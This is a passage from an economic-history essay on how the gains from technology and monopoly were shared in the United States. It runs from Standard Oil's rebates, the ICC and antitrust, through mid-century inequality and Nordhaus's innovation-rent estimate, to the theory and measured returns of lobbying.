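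Oil producers boycotted the scheme's members, Congress investigated, and in 1872 the railways revoked the contracts before they took effect. Rumours of the scheme still helped Standard, which in 1871 and 1872 bought all but three or four of Cleveland's 35 to 40 refineries, many from owners who had heard about the plan. Standard also kept receiving rebates.

Standard's defenders have always argued that it earned its rebates by being cheap to serve, and the argument has some merit. Railway executives claimed that a steady 60 carloads a day would let them run trains carrying only oil between Cleveland and New York, cutting the round trip from 30 days to 10 and the money tied up in wagons from $900,000 to $300,000. Standard also did its own loading and took on the risk of fire. Crane accepts that such savings could justify part of the rebates, but nobody has shown that the rebates were proportional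 to the savings, and Standard's own lawyers did not argue this in court. The drawbacks, which were fees Standard collected on rivals' barrels, are even harder to defend because they did not reduce the railway's cost of carrying those barrels. Klein (2012), in *The "Hub-and-Spoke" Conspiracy that Created the Standard Oil Monopoly*, describes the importance of the preferential rates as almost universally accepted, though Michael Reksulak and William Shughart have recently revived the efficiency defence.

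Pipelines later gave Standard the same advantage without the railways' help. According to *The Standard Oil Trust Continued*, pipeline charges were at least as high as the railway rate, although pumping oil cost much less. Refiners without their own pipelines had to stay close to the oil fields and sell nearby, while Standard could refine beside the big ports.

### Who gained from cheaper kerosene

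Kerosene nonetheless became very cheap. Williamson, Andreano and Menezes (1966), in *The American Petroleum Industry*, give an average New York wholesale price of 26.6 cents a gallon in 1865–69 and 6.1 cents in 1890–94. Measured in gold, other prices fell by roughly a third, so kerosene became about two thirds cheaper relative to other goods. Williamson and colleagues attribute the fall in kerosene prices to cheaper refining, better storage and, above all, shipping oil in bulk.

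Standard's admirers credit the company. One test of this claim is the gap between crude oil and kerosene prices, which had to cover refiners' costs and profits. The yearly prices below come from Ida Tarbell's tables in *The History of the Standard Oil Company* (1904), a journalist's attack on the firm, with crude prices converted at 42 gallons to the barrel.

| Cents per gallon | Crude at the wells | Kerosene in New York | Gap |
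|---|---|---|---|
| 1866 | 8.9 | 42.5 | 33.6 |
| 1871 | 10.5 | 24.3 | 13.8 |
| 1874 | 2.7 | 13.0 | 10.3 |
| 1876 | 6.1 | 19.1 | 13.0 |
| 1879 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| 1885 | 2.1 | 8.1 | 6.0 |
| 1894 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| 1903 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 4.8 |

The early figures are in paper money, which was worth less than gold until 1879. Even allowing for that, the gap more than halved between 1866 and 1874, while dozens of refiners were competing. In the 24 years after 1879, when Standard claimed 95% of the country's refining, the gap narrowed by only about a fifth. It was narrowest in the early 1890s, when Russian oil was competing in Europe, and then widened again.

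The jump in 1876 shows how much control the company could exert over prices. It had drawn nine tenths of the country's refiners into an alliance that limited output, and it held the price up through the winter. Tarbell reports that one cargo sold at 35 cents a gallon had cost less than 10 cents, and that in 1877 Standard Oil of Ohio paid dividends of $3.2 million on a stated capital of $3.5 million. But the high price brought in new refineries and revived the Scottish shale-oil industry, and within three years the gap had more than halved. After that Standard was more careful, at least where it had competitors. Figures given to an Ohio Senate inquiry in 1898 show that it sold one grade of oil in bulk at prices ranging from 3.5 to 25 cents a gallon around the country. Freight to Texas or Wyoming accounts for some of that range, but hardly all of it.

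So buyers got a large part of the saving and Standard kept a rent, an outcome somewhere between the first two rows of the translation example. As with British cloth, many of the buyers were foreign, and the United States exported more than half of its kerosene throughout the period. But customers at home mattered politically. *Kerosene Is King*, a history of those customers, notes that reformers like Tarbell saw them as a decisive force against the company.

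### Did the railways capture their regulator?

The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 banned rebates and pools, required reasonable rates, and created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to enforce these rules. Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that many railway managers had wanted a federal commission because the law could stop the rate wars that their own pools could not. Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president in 1892 to leave the ICC alone, arguing that it satisfied the public's demand for supervision but did very little supervising. Paul MacAvoy, in *The Economic Effects of Regulation* (1965), found that grain rates from Chicago to the east coast held up better in the first years of the ICC than they had under the pools.

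Later events count against this view. The railways challenged the ICC in court, which they would not have needed to do if they had captured it, and in 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that it had no power to set rates. The railways did welcome the Elkins Act of 1903, which made it an offence to accept a rebate as well as to give one, because large shippers had been pressuring them into giving rebates for years. But the Hepburn Act of 1906 let the ICC cap their rates, and after 1910 the commission rejected several of the increases they requested. Albro Martin's *Enterprise Denied* (1971) argues that those refusals deprived the railways of investment.

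The case for capture is much stronger after 1935, when Congress also put long-distance trucking under the ICC. For the next 45 years the commission shielded railways and established trucking firms from cheaper newcomers, and the economist George Stigler drew on regulation of this kind for a general theory of capture. The earlier period seems better described as a fight between railways and shippers over the ICC, in which each won for a while.

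### Reforms that took twenty years

Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890 with only one vote against it. The Act outlawed agreements in restraint of trade and attempts to monopolise. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil Company v. United States (1911)*, courts at first applied it to strikes and boycotts and rarely to industrial monopolies, and in 1895 the Supreme Court largely exempted manufacturing. The courts did apply it to price-fixing between separate firms, which gave those firms a reason to merge. Naomi Lamoreaux, in *The Great Merger Movement in American Business* (1985), counts more than 1,800 firms that disappeared into consolidations between 1895 and 1904. She attributes the mergers more to the price wars of the 1890s, but the Act may well have made American industry more concentrated in its first decade.

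When an Ohio court ordered Standard Oil to dissolve its trust, an arrangement under which nine trustees ran dozens of nominally separate companies, Standard kept control by selling 64 of the companies to 20 others that it still owned, according to the ABA Journal's *May 15, 1911*. It later reorganised under the laws of New Jersey, which allowed one company to hold shares in others. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld a federal order to break up Standard, and the parent company gave up its 33 major subsidiaries.

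The order took no wealth from the owners. Each shareholder received shares in all the new companies, so Rockefeller owned the same fraction of every piece as he had of the whole, and his fortune then tripled. *Titan Agonistes* (2004) finds that the main events of the case produced no statistically significant abnormal returns for Standard's shareholders, so they do not appear to have expected much harm from it. They also had less to lose by then, because competition had cut Standard's share of refining capacity from at least 90% in 1880 to 64% in 1911, mainly after prospectors found oil in places where it did not control the supply, such as California and the Gulf Coast. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* treats the break-up as superfluous for this reason, which goes a little too far because the separated companies could now make their own decisions. Standard's head office had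 refused to pay for a process that roughly doubled the petrol obtainable from a barrel of crude, and the Indiana company built it soon after the split.

The income tax took almost as long. In 1894 Congress put a 2% tax on incomes above $4,000, which very few households had. The Supreme Court struck it down the next year by five votes to four, ruling that a tax on income from property had to be divided among the states by population. Reversing that decision took a constitutional amendment, which some conservatives in Congress supported in 1909 because they expected the states to reject it. The states ratified it in 1913. The first rates ran from 1% to 7%, so the tax redistributed almost nothing at first. The two world wars led Congress to raise rates sharply. The top rate reached 77% in 1918, fell to 25% by 1925, and went to 94% in 1944.

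The Tillman Act of 1907, which banned corporate gifts to federal election campaigns, probably had the least effect of these reforms. Congress passed it after revelations that life insurance companies had put policyholders' money into presidential campaigns, but gave no agency the job of enforcing it. Executives could still give money personally and recover it from the firm as a bonus. Congress created a commission to enforce the rules only after Watergate prosecutors found in the 1970s that a number of large companies had given illegally to Richard Nixon's re-election campaign.

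### Why incomes became more equal in the 1940s

*Income Inequality in the United States* (Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez, 2003) estimates from tax records that the richest tenth's share of pre-tax income fell from about 45% in the late 1930s to about 33% by the end of the Second World War, and stayed near that level until the 1970s. *How Pronounced Is the U-Curve?* (Vincent Geloso and colleagues, 2022) corrects the early tax data and finds a smaller fall. Pay also kept up with production. *Understanding the Historic Divergence Between Productivity and a Typical Worker's Pay* (Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel, 2015) calculates that output per hour rose 96.7% between 1948 and 1973, while typical workers' hourly pay rose 91.3%. The equivalent figures for Britain between 1780 and 1840, according to Allen, were 46% and 12%.

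Unions are one explanation for the fall in inequality. The Wagner Act of 1935 made employers bargain with any union chosen by a majority of their workers, and banned them from firing people for joining. Many firms ignored the law until the Supreme Court upheld it in 1937. Membership peaked at nearly 30% of workers in 1955, according to an article on Bunk, an American history site. Unions grew as inequality fell, but the Second World War could have caused both, and until recently researchers had little data on individual union members from before 1973.

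Henry Farber, Daniel Herbst and colleagues (2021) found a way round this in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century*. They used about 980,000 responses to opinion polls, chiefly Gallup's, which had asked since 1936 whether anyone in the household belonged to a union. Union households earned roughly 10% to 20% more than comparable non-union ones throughout, whether unions had many members or few, but the makeup of the membership changed. At the mid-century peak, members were much less educated than other workers and more likely to be non-white, so the extra pay went to households that would otherwise have been well below the average. A 15% gain, for example, would lift a family from 80% of average income to 92%.

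Farber and colleagues also compare states to separate the effect of unions from other causes. The 1935 law and wartime production raised union membership much more in some states than in others, partly because the National War Labor Board, which settled labour disputes during the war, helped unions in defence plants keep their members. Inequality fell further in states where these shocks had raised membership more. Farber and colleagues conclude that unions account for a significant share of the fall in inequality between the mid-1930s and the late 1940s. But war contracts also brought well-paid factory jobs, which could have narrowed income gaps even without unions, and statistical controls can only partly account for this.

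Schooling is the main rival explanation. About 9% of young Americans finished high school in 1910 and about half did in 1940. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz argue in *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008) that the growing supply of educated workers held down the extra pay for education. This convincingly explains a slow decline and why the gap did not reopen after the war, but the supply of graduates cannot have changed fast enough to explain a sharp drop in four or five years.

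The war itself seems the best explanation for the sharp drop in inequality. Factories badly needed unskilled workers, and from 1942 the government controlled pay but readily approved raises for the lowest earners. Inequality stayed low after those controls ended soon after the war, so something else must have kept it low. Piketty's account of how the war drove down returns on capital fits Europe better than the United States, where no factories were bombed. Taxes probably did more to reduce American fortunes. The top rate was 91% for most of the period from 1951 to 1963, although few people paid close to that because of deductions and a much lower rate on capital gains. A tax cannot directly lower pre-tax incomes, but it can make executives less inclined to bargain for a huge salary, and it slows the growth of large fortunes.

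Most plausibly, the war made the change sudden, and unions, schools and taxes made it last. The change did not reach everyone equally. The Wagner Act excluded farm and domestic workers, who included a large share of Black workers in the South.

### Nordhaus's 2.2%

None of this shows how much the owners of new technology were keeping. William Nordhaus tried to measure that for the whole economy in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are the rents a firm earns by innovating, like the machine owner's in the translation example.

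Nordhaus modelled how much of a new cost saving an innovator keeps at first, by cutting its price by less than the saving, and how fast that advantage shrinks as patents expire and rivals copy the idea. He fitted the model to profits, prices and productivity in American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001. He estimated the initial share at about 7% and judged that the advantage shrinks by about 20% a year.

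Take an innovation that saves $100 a year for ever. The innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second, $4.48 in the third and so on, while everyone else gets the remainder. To compare the two streams, future money has to be discounted, because a dollar later is worth less than a dollar now. If *a* is the initial share, *d* the yearly rate at which it shrinks and *r* the discount rate after allowing for growth, then

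share kept = *a* × *r* ÷ (*r* + *d*).

Nordhaus's published figures are consistent with one another at a discount rate of about 9%. At that rate, the innovator's stream of profits is worth $7 ÷ 0.29, or about $24, and the whole saving is worth $100 ÷ 0.09, or about $1,111, so the innovator keeps 2.2%. Across the economy, profits from innovation added only 0.19 percentage points a year to the return on firms' capital.

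This estimate is the best single piece of evidence that the gains from technology usually go to people other than its owners, but it covers less than people who quote it tend to assume. It counts only rents from innovation, not those from land, licences or an old monopoly such as Standard's pipelines. It treats all productivity growth as innovation, including gains from public research that no firm could have charged for, which lowers the innovators' share. It also counts high pay for an innovating firm's engineers and managers as a cost rather than profit. Because the total gains are so large, the innovators' 2.2% can still make a few people extraordinarily rich. The model does not track what displaced workers lose or which households receive the other 97.8%.

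The result also depends on conditions in those years. If innovators initially kept half of each saving and lost only 5% of their advantage a year, the same formula would give them 32%. Patent terms, antitrust policy and the ease of copying all affect the initial share and the rate of loss, and both may be quite different in the AI industry.

### Opening Bell's patents

In 1956 the government changed both numbers for one company, AT&T. AT&T and its subsidiaries, the Bell System, owned or controlled 98% of American long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones. Its operating companies bought their equipment from its manufacturer, Western Electric, which used technology from its research arm, Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented. In 1949 the Justice Department had filed a suit that sought to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three companies.

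Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, describe how Bell avoided this. The Defense Department relied on Bell Labs for weapons research and lobbied hard for the company. The attorney general invited Bell to propose concessions that would do it "no real injury", and Bell offered to license its patents. The final settlement was somewhat tougher. It made all 7,820 existing patents free to almost anyone and barred Bell from any business outside telecommunications, but it left the company intact. AT&T's shares outperformed the market by about 11% in early 1954, as the outlines of a deal emerged, so investors evidently thought the owners had done well.

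The study measures the effect of the free patents by counting how often other companies' later patents cited them. It matches 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same year and technical field that had been cited equally often before 1949. The two groups were cited at similar rates until 1954. Then citations of Bell's patents rose, and over five years they were 17% higher than they would otherwise have been. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two thirds of the increase. Start-ups and individuals cited the patents 32% more, while large, old companies cited them only about 6% more. Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chip maker Intel, thought the lawsuit had allowed the commercial semiconductor industry to get started.

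The study finds no increase in innovation in telephone equipment, the industry targeted by the lawsuit. A newcomer could now use Bell's inventions for free, but it had nobody to sell to, because Bell's operating companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. The published version (2020) also finds a lasting rise in innovation only in other fields. Patent citations are a rough measure of progress and a poor guide to prices. Bell was also an unusual case, since regulators set its rate of return and it had less to lose from giving patents away than a company whose business depends on them. Even so, the contrast between telephone equipment and other fields suggests that free access to a technology may not be enough to bring competition.

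### Luck, war and law

The gains spread partly because of events that nobody planned for that purpose. Drillers happened to find oil in places where Standard Oil was weak. The Second World War raised the pay of unskilled Americans more than any law Congress had passed by 1941, and the government introduced mass taxation to fund it. A government that wanted to repeat the shared growth of the 1940s could not recreate those wartime conditions, and would not want to.

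Other conditions were policy choices. Towns and states used local taxes to build free high schools, often decades before the benefit appeared in wages. Congress and the states restored the income tax, Congress gave unions legal protection, and the Justice Department opened Bell's patents to other companies. Congress also restricted immigration sharply in 1924, which probably raised the pay of workers already in the country and hurt the people it kept out.

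Owners fought several of these measures and lost, and the laws stayed in force and shifted real income. That counts against the claim that wealth can always block redistribution. But the Wagner Act passed during the Depression, when business had little public standing, and high tax rates came with war. In calmer times owners recovered some ground. In 1947 a new Congress overrode President Truman's veto to pass the Taft–Hartley Act, which let states ban contracts that required every worker in a unionised workplace to pay dues. By 1979 the top rate of income tax had fallen to 70%, and fewer than one in four American employees belonged to a union.

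## 1965–2024: how lobbying was explained and measured

By 1965 the Interstate Commerce Commission had spent thirty years shielding railways and trucking firms from cheaper competitors. The people who paid the higher freight charges vastly outnumbered the owners who collected them, and they could vote. Over the next three decades economists tried to explain why small groups of owners so often prevailed over much larger groups of voters. From the late 1990s American lobbyists had to report their spending to Congress, and researchers could start to measure what the spending achieved, though the early measurements have held up less well than the economists' explanations.

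### Why five firms can outlobby 100 million households

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a shared interest often fail to pursue it, because each benefits from success whether or not they contributed. Small groups have this problem much less than large ones.

Suppose a bill would raise prices and so transfer $10 billion from 100 million households to five firms. Each household would lose $100 and each firm would gain $2 billion. Suppose also that a $20 million campaign, for or against, would shift the bill's chance of passing by five percentage points. To one firm, that shift is worth 5% of $2 billion, or $100 million, so it would pay for the whole campaign even though four rivals would share the benefit. To one household, the shift is worth $5, less than the value of the time most people would need to read the bill. Together the households have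 $500 million at stake, and they could fund an opposing campaign with 20 cents each. But somebody has to collect the money, and a household that refuses to pay is just as well protected as one that pays.

Olson knew that some large groups do organise, and thought they did so by offering members benefits outsiders couldn't get, such as insurance, or by making membership compulsory, as unions did in some workplaces. His theory explains less about politicians and campaigners who take up the cause of people who never organised. In 1966, a year after the book appeared, Congress imposed safety standards on a handful of rich car makers, largely because the young lawyer Ralph Nader had turned their safety record into a scandal.

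### What a rent is worth fighting for

Gordon Tullock pointed out in 1967 that a law like this costs society more than the higher prices suggest. The $10 billion only changes hands, but the lawyers and lobbyists who fight over it could have been producing something. Anne Krueger named this rent-seeking in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974). Her examples came from countries that rationed imports by licence. Where officials handed out licences in proportion to factory size, firms built factories and left them partly idle. She estimated that rents from import licences and several other government controls came to about 7% of national income in India in 1964, and that rents from import licences alone came to about 15% in Turkey in 1968. She reasoned that competition for such rents could waste nearly as much.

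How much of a rent do rivals burn in fighting for it? In 1980 Tullock modelled the fight as a lottery, in which each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Let two equal rivals spend *x* and *y* on a rent worth *R*. The expected profit of the one spending *x* is

*R* × *x* ÷ (*x* + *y*) − *x*.

An extra dollar of spending raises its expected winnings by *R* × *y* ÷ (*x* + *y*)². It keeps spending until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar, which happens when *R* × *y* = (*x* + *y*)². Its equal rival does the same calculation, so both spend the same amount. Setting *y* = *x* gives *Rx* = 4*x*², so *x* = *R*/4.

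When two rivals compete for a rent of $2 billion, each spends $500 million, so half the rent is wasted. The waste grows with the number of rivals, and ten would together spend 90% of the rent.

Actual lobbying spending is far lower. Companies, unions and all other interests together reported spending about $3.5 billion on federal lobbying in 2019, less than many individual tax breaks are worth. Olson's argument partly explains the gap. Suppose a firm with $2 billion at stake faces a consumer group that can raise money only as if it had $100 million at stake. By the same method, the firm spends about $91 million, the group spends about $4.5 million, and the firm wins 95% of the time. Because a firm can win cheaply against a weak opponent, low spending is poor evidence that there is little to gain.

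### Policy at a price

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) reversed the usual view of regulation by arguing that firms often want it. He argued that the state can do things for firms that they can't legally do themselves, such as fixing prices, restricting substitutes and keeping out new competitors. He thought an established industry would usually prefer a barrier to entry over a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it.

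His theory that industries control their regulators doesn't easily explain why Congress opened the airlines to competition in 1978 and trucking in 1980, over the objections of most established carriers and the truckers' union. Sam Peltzman had already softened the theory in 1976 by supposing that officials weigh an industry's support against voters' anger at high prices, and so usually stop short of giving the industry a full monopoly price. *Corporations and Regulators* (2013) reduces capture to a simple purchase, in which the firm and the regulator make a deal only if they can find a price between what the regulator loses by giving way and what the firm gains.

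Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman modelled such a deal in *Protection for Sale* (1994). Interest groups offer a politician contributions that vary with the policy, and the politician picks the policy that gives the best combination of contributions and public welfare. Suppose an industry gains $10 million from each percentage point of tariff. The politician wants $1 million to accept the harm from a 1% tariff, $4 million for 2% and $9 million for 3%, with the amount rising as the square of the tariff. Going from 4% to 5% costs the industry $9 million and gains it $10 million. The next point would cost $11 million, so the industry stops at 5% and pays $25 million for protection worth $50 million. If the politician minded the harm twice as much, the industry would buy a tariff of only 2.5%.

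In this model, consumers who never organise influence policy only to the extent that the politician cares about their welfare. In 1999, Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi tested the model on American trade barriers and found that it fitted the pattern, provided that politicians cared about general welfare many times more than about contributions. This is surprising for a theory about buying policy, because firms should have had to offer such reluctant politicians much more than they did.

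### The $220 return

The most famous measurement of lobbying's payoff comes from a tax holiday. Until 2017 the United States taxed its companies on profits earned anywhere in the world, generally at 35%, but let them put off paying on most foreign profits until they brought the money home, so many kept it abroad. In the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004, Congress gave them one chance to bring it back at a maximum rate of 5.25%.

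The opportunity came from an unrelated trade dispute. The World Trade Organization had ruled an American export subsidy illegal, and from March 2004 the European Union imposed tariffs that rose every month until Congress repealed the subsidy. Repeal would save the Treasury about $50 billion, and companies began proposing ways to spend it. More than fifty multinationals, including Apple, Intel and Eli Lilly, formed a coalition to ask for the tax holiday.

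It was also unusually easy to measure. Tax returns are confidential, but companies had to disclose in their audited accounts how much they brought home under the Act. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz used these disclosures in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (2009) to calculate that firms lobbying for the provision saved more than $220 for every dollar they spent, a return of 22,000%. In total, the firms spent $283 million on lobbying and saved $62 billion in tax, according to the blog post *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%* (2009). The Christian Science Monitor (2009) reported that Eli Lilly alone spent $8.52 million and saved over $2 billion.

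Congress meant the money that companies brought back from abroad to go to investment and jobs in the United States. Dharmapala, Foley and Forbes (2011) found that shareholders received between 60 and 92 cents of each extra dollar brought back.

### Why the average return is much lower

Stephen Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody knew whether a return of $220 per dollar of lobbying was normal. There are good reasons to think it wasn't, and an invented example shows how far off such a figure can be. Suppose a group of companies lobbies for 100 bills, each worth $1 billion to them, and spends $5 million on each. Five bills pass, but four of them would have passed without lobbying. Counting only a bill that passed, the return looks like $200 per dollar. Across all 100 bills, the companies spent $500 million to gain one extra bill worth $1 billion, a return of $2 per dollar.

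| What the analyst compares | Gain | Spending | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bill that passed | $1 billion | $5 million | $200 |
| All five bills that passed, and all spending | $5 billion | $500 million | $10 |
| The one extra bill, and all spending | $1 billion | $500 million | $2 |

The companies earned $2 for each dollar they spent on lobbying. Anyone who looked only at a winning bill would conclude that they earned $200. A company may even lose money on lobbying, as WFIT (2012), a Florida public radio station, noted in its report on the tax holiday study.

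Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, tried to improve on the original estimate for the same law. They measured how much each firm had increased its lobbying over the previous two years and tried to separate spending aimed at the tax holiday from the rest. They did this using the politics of the member of Congress each firm had historically supported most, reasoning that a firm with a conservative ally would have less persuading to do on a tax cut and so need to spend less. They estimated that an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with $32.35 million of tax saved for the median firm, about a seventh of the original figure, and said their method would tend to give an upper bound.

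Even $32 is hard to interpret as a return on lobbying, because the tax holiday was open to any company with profits abroad. A firm that hadn't lobbied got the same rate as Eli Lilly. Firms with more profits overseas also saved more and had more reason to lobby. Similar problems affect the whole field. In a review of research on lobbying, de Figueiredo and Richter stress how hard it is to establish cause and effect, since firms choose when to lobby and something researchers can't observe may drive both the lobbying and the result.

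The evidence on taxes in general is similar, and so are the doubts about it. Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons (2009), in *Lobbying and Taxes*, used the accounts of all American firms that publish them and found that firms that spent more on lobbying in one year paid a lower effective tax rate in the next. For the average firm that lobbies, 1% more spending was associated with a rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower. Taken literally, even the lower end of that range implies that a firm could remove most or all of a 35% tax rate by spending about 50% more on lobbying. This is implausible, so the estimate either applies only to very small changes in spending or includes firms that lobbied because a tax break was already on its way.

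*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) starts with every energy proposal before Congress in 2007 and 2008, not only the successful ones. Proposals often move from one bill to another, so Kang used software to compare the wording of bill sections and tracked 538 separate policies through 445 bills. Congress enacted 45 of the policies. Energy companies and their trade associations spent $607.9 million on lobbying in those two years. At least one of the four main industry coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, renewables) lobbied on 460 of the 538 policies.

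An industry can profit from lobbying that rarely changes the law. On average, all this lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment by about 0.05 percentage points. But the average policy was worth over $500 million to a coalition, and 0.05% of $500 million is $250,000. Coalitions typically spent less than that on a single policy, and Kang estimates their average return at 137% to 152%, or about $1.40 of profit on each dollar.

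Kang's return is the most believable of these figures, but it rests on a strong assumption. Lobbying reports don't break down a company's spending by policy, so Kang assumed that coalitions spend until one more dollar would bring in only one dollar. The method therefore could not have found that companies were wasting their money. Some outside evidence supports the values it produced. For 27 policies the law stated how much the government would spend, and the average was $736 million, close to the model's $770 million for a policy directly affecting renewable energy. Kang also notes that the most valuable lobbying may happen before anyone drafts a bill, by keeping an idea off the agenda, and no study of bills can detect that.

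### Paying for access

Many lobbyists used to work in Congress. Their clients might be paying for their knowledge of subjects such as tax or energy law, or for their connections. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separated the two by studying lobbyists whose former boss, a senator, left office. These lobbyists lost a connection in power but knew as much as before. Their revenue fell by 24%. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator was more senior. Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) reports that revenue also fell in a small group of unexpected departures, so lobbyists winding down in advance can't explain the drop.

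So clients pay for access, but that doesn't show that access changes the law, since they could be overpaying. Demand is strong. LegiStorm, a company that sells data on congressional staff, counted a record 866 moves from Congress into lobbying in 2025, 60% more than the year before. Some of that increase is the usual rebound after an election year, but the previous record, 777 in 2007, was also set in the year after an election.

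Investors may value lobbying too. In 2007 Congress passed a law restricting gifts, favours and moves into lobbying, and shares in firms that lobbied fell by 0.7% to 1.4% relative to what market movements would predict, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby*. For a company worth $50 billion, 0.7% is $350 million, many times what any firm spends on lobbyists in a year. But credit markets were seizing up in the same weeks, and some of the biggest lobbyists were banks, so the new law may not explain the whole fall.

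### Why is there so little money in politics?

If $1 reliably bought even $32, firms would keep spending more until the return fell. Tullock asked in 1972 why they spend so little, and Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) examined the question for campaign contributions in *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?* Candidates, parties and other groups spent about $3 billion on the 2000 elections, while the federal government spent nearly $1.8 trillion that year. Most contributions came from individuals, and the total had probably fallen as a share of the economy over the previous century. Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that giving is mainly a form of political participation that people do more of as they get richer, like going to concerts.

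Ansolabehere and colleagues also reanalysed how legislators vote, and found little relationship with contributions once they controlled for the legislator and the constituency. Members who receive money from an industry tend to vote its way, but mostly because the industry gives to people who already agree with it or who represent its workers.

This is strong evidence against the crude idea that donations buy votes. It is less informative about lobbying, on which American businesses spend far more. Legislators can also do an industry many favours without a vote, by rewriting a clause or letting a bill die in committee. The data also predate the 2010 court rulings that let independent groups raise unlimited sums for elections.

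Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues studied lobbying in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They picked 98 issues at random from those lobbyists were working on, interviewed the main advocates on each side and followed the issues from 1999 to 2002. Policy had not changed on roughly six in ten of them by the end. Kang summarises the results as showing that lobbying had very little effect in general, and that better-resourced groups did only modestly better when they were defending existing policy. The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopoly, cites the book in *Democracy for Sale* (2021) as showing that outcomes favour whichever side has the most lobbying resources, but the link between resources and outcomes was much weaker than that suggests.

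Money is a poor predictor of who wins a lobbying fight, partly because there is usually money on both sides. A bank may be fighting a retailer, or a drug company may be fighting an insurer. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't help people whose interests no rich organisation shares.

### What the status quo protects

Baumgartner and colleagues found that defenders of existing policy have a large advantage. They need to stop a proposal only once, because it has to pass every stage. Congress also has little time, so supporters of a change struggle to interest anyone in most issues. Opponents can also easily argue that nobody knows what the change would do.

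If a bill must get through a committee and a floor vote in each chamber and then win the president's approval, and has a 70% chance at each of these five stages, it becomes law about 17% of the time. Opponents who halve its chances at any one stage cut that to 8%, while supporters who make one stage certain raise it only to 24%. Opponents can also choose the stage where they have the most support.

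Kang's estimates point the same way. A coalition spending $3 million could lower a policy's chance of passing by up to 1.2 percentage points but raise it by at most 0.05, though this gap may disappear under a different version of the model. Firmer evidence comes from the climate bill that the House passed in 2009 and the Senate never voted on. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode used share prices to work out which firms investors expected to lose from it. Lobbying by these firms was significantly more effective than lobbying by other firms, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. Meng and Rode (2019) estimated that lobbying overall cut the bill's chances by 13 percentage points. This is far more than Kang found for the typical energy policy, perhaps because lobbying works differently on very large bills.

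If automation moves income from wages to rents and the public wants some of it back, that takes a new tax or benefit, which has to pass every stage of the legislative process. Owners who want to keep the gain only have to block it at one stage, which is easier. They can also benefit when existing laws stay the same. Congress last raised the federal minimum wage in 2009, and by 2024 inflation had cut its value by nearly a third. A tax system that relies mainly on wages would also weaken without any change in the law if wages became a smaller share of income.

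The same bias protects redistribution that already exists. In 2017 Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress and still failed, by one vote in the Senate, to repeal much of the law that had extended health insurance to millions of poorer Americans. Old-age pensions have survived every attempt at deep cuts. Owners who want a new privilege also have to get it through Congress, and the multinationals that sought one in 2004 might have waited years without the trade dispute. A tax on a new kind of rent is therefore much easier to keep than to introduce, and probably easier to introduce before the rent has made anyone rich enough to fight it.

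### Whose preferences become policy?

Studies of lobbying compare organised groups with one another. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the influence of those groups, and of the rich, with that of everyone else. They took 1,779 poll questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in US national policy and checked whether each change happened within four years. For each question, they estimated support among Americans with middle incomes and among those at the 90th income percentile. They also added up the positions of 43 powerful interest groups.

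When Gilens and Page put the preferences of middle-income people, affluent people and interest groups into one statistical model, middle-income opinion had almost no effect on policy, though it had seemed to predict policy well when considered alone. The effects of the other two remained large. Policies that four in five affluent people supported passed about 45% of the time, against 18% for those that only one in five supported. The estimated effect of business groups was nearly twice that of mass-membership groups such as unions. Newspapers took the study to mean that the United States was an oligarchy.

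Middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things (the correlation between their views was 0.78), which makes their influence hard to separate. A statistical model has to estimate each group's influence from the few cases where they differ, and small errors in measuring opinion can make one group's influence look like the other's. Omar Bashir (2015) ran the method on simulated data and found that it could badly underestimate the influence of middle-income Americans. He also noted that the model accounted for only about 7% of the variation in policy outcomes, so even the rich fail to get most of what they want.

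*When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, found that majorities of affluent and middle-income people agreed on about 90% of policy questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%. If each group had an even chance of winning each time, a split at least this uneven would occur about two times in five.

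Peter Enns (2015) made a different argument, based on levels of support. Suppose 40%, 55% and 70% of middle-income people back three proposals, and affluent support is ten points higher for each. A Congress that listened only to the affluent would still give priority to the proposals the middle supports most. Gilens replied that this is democracy by coincidence, which lasts only as long as the rich happen to agree with the middle. He has a point, but if the two groups agree nine times in ten, there is much less oligarchy to explain.

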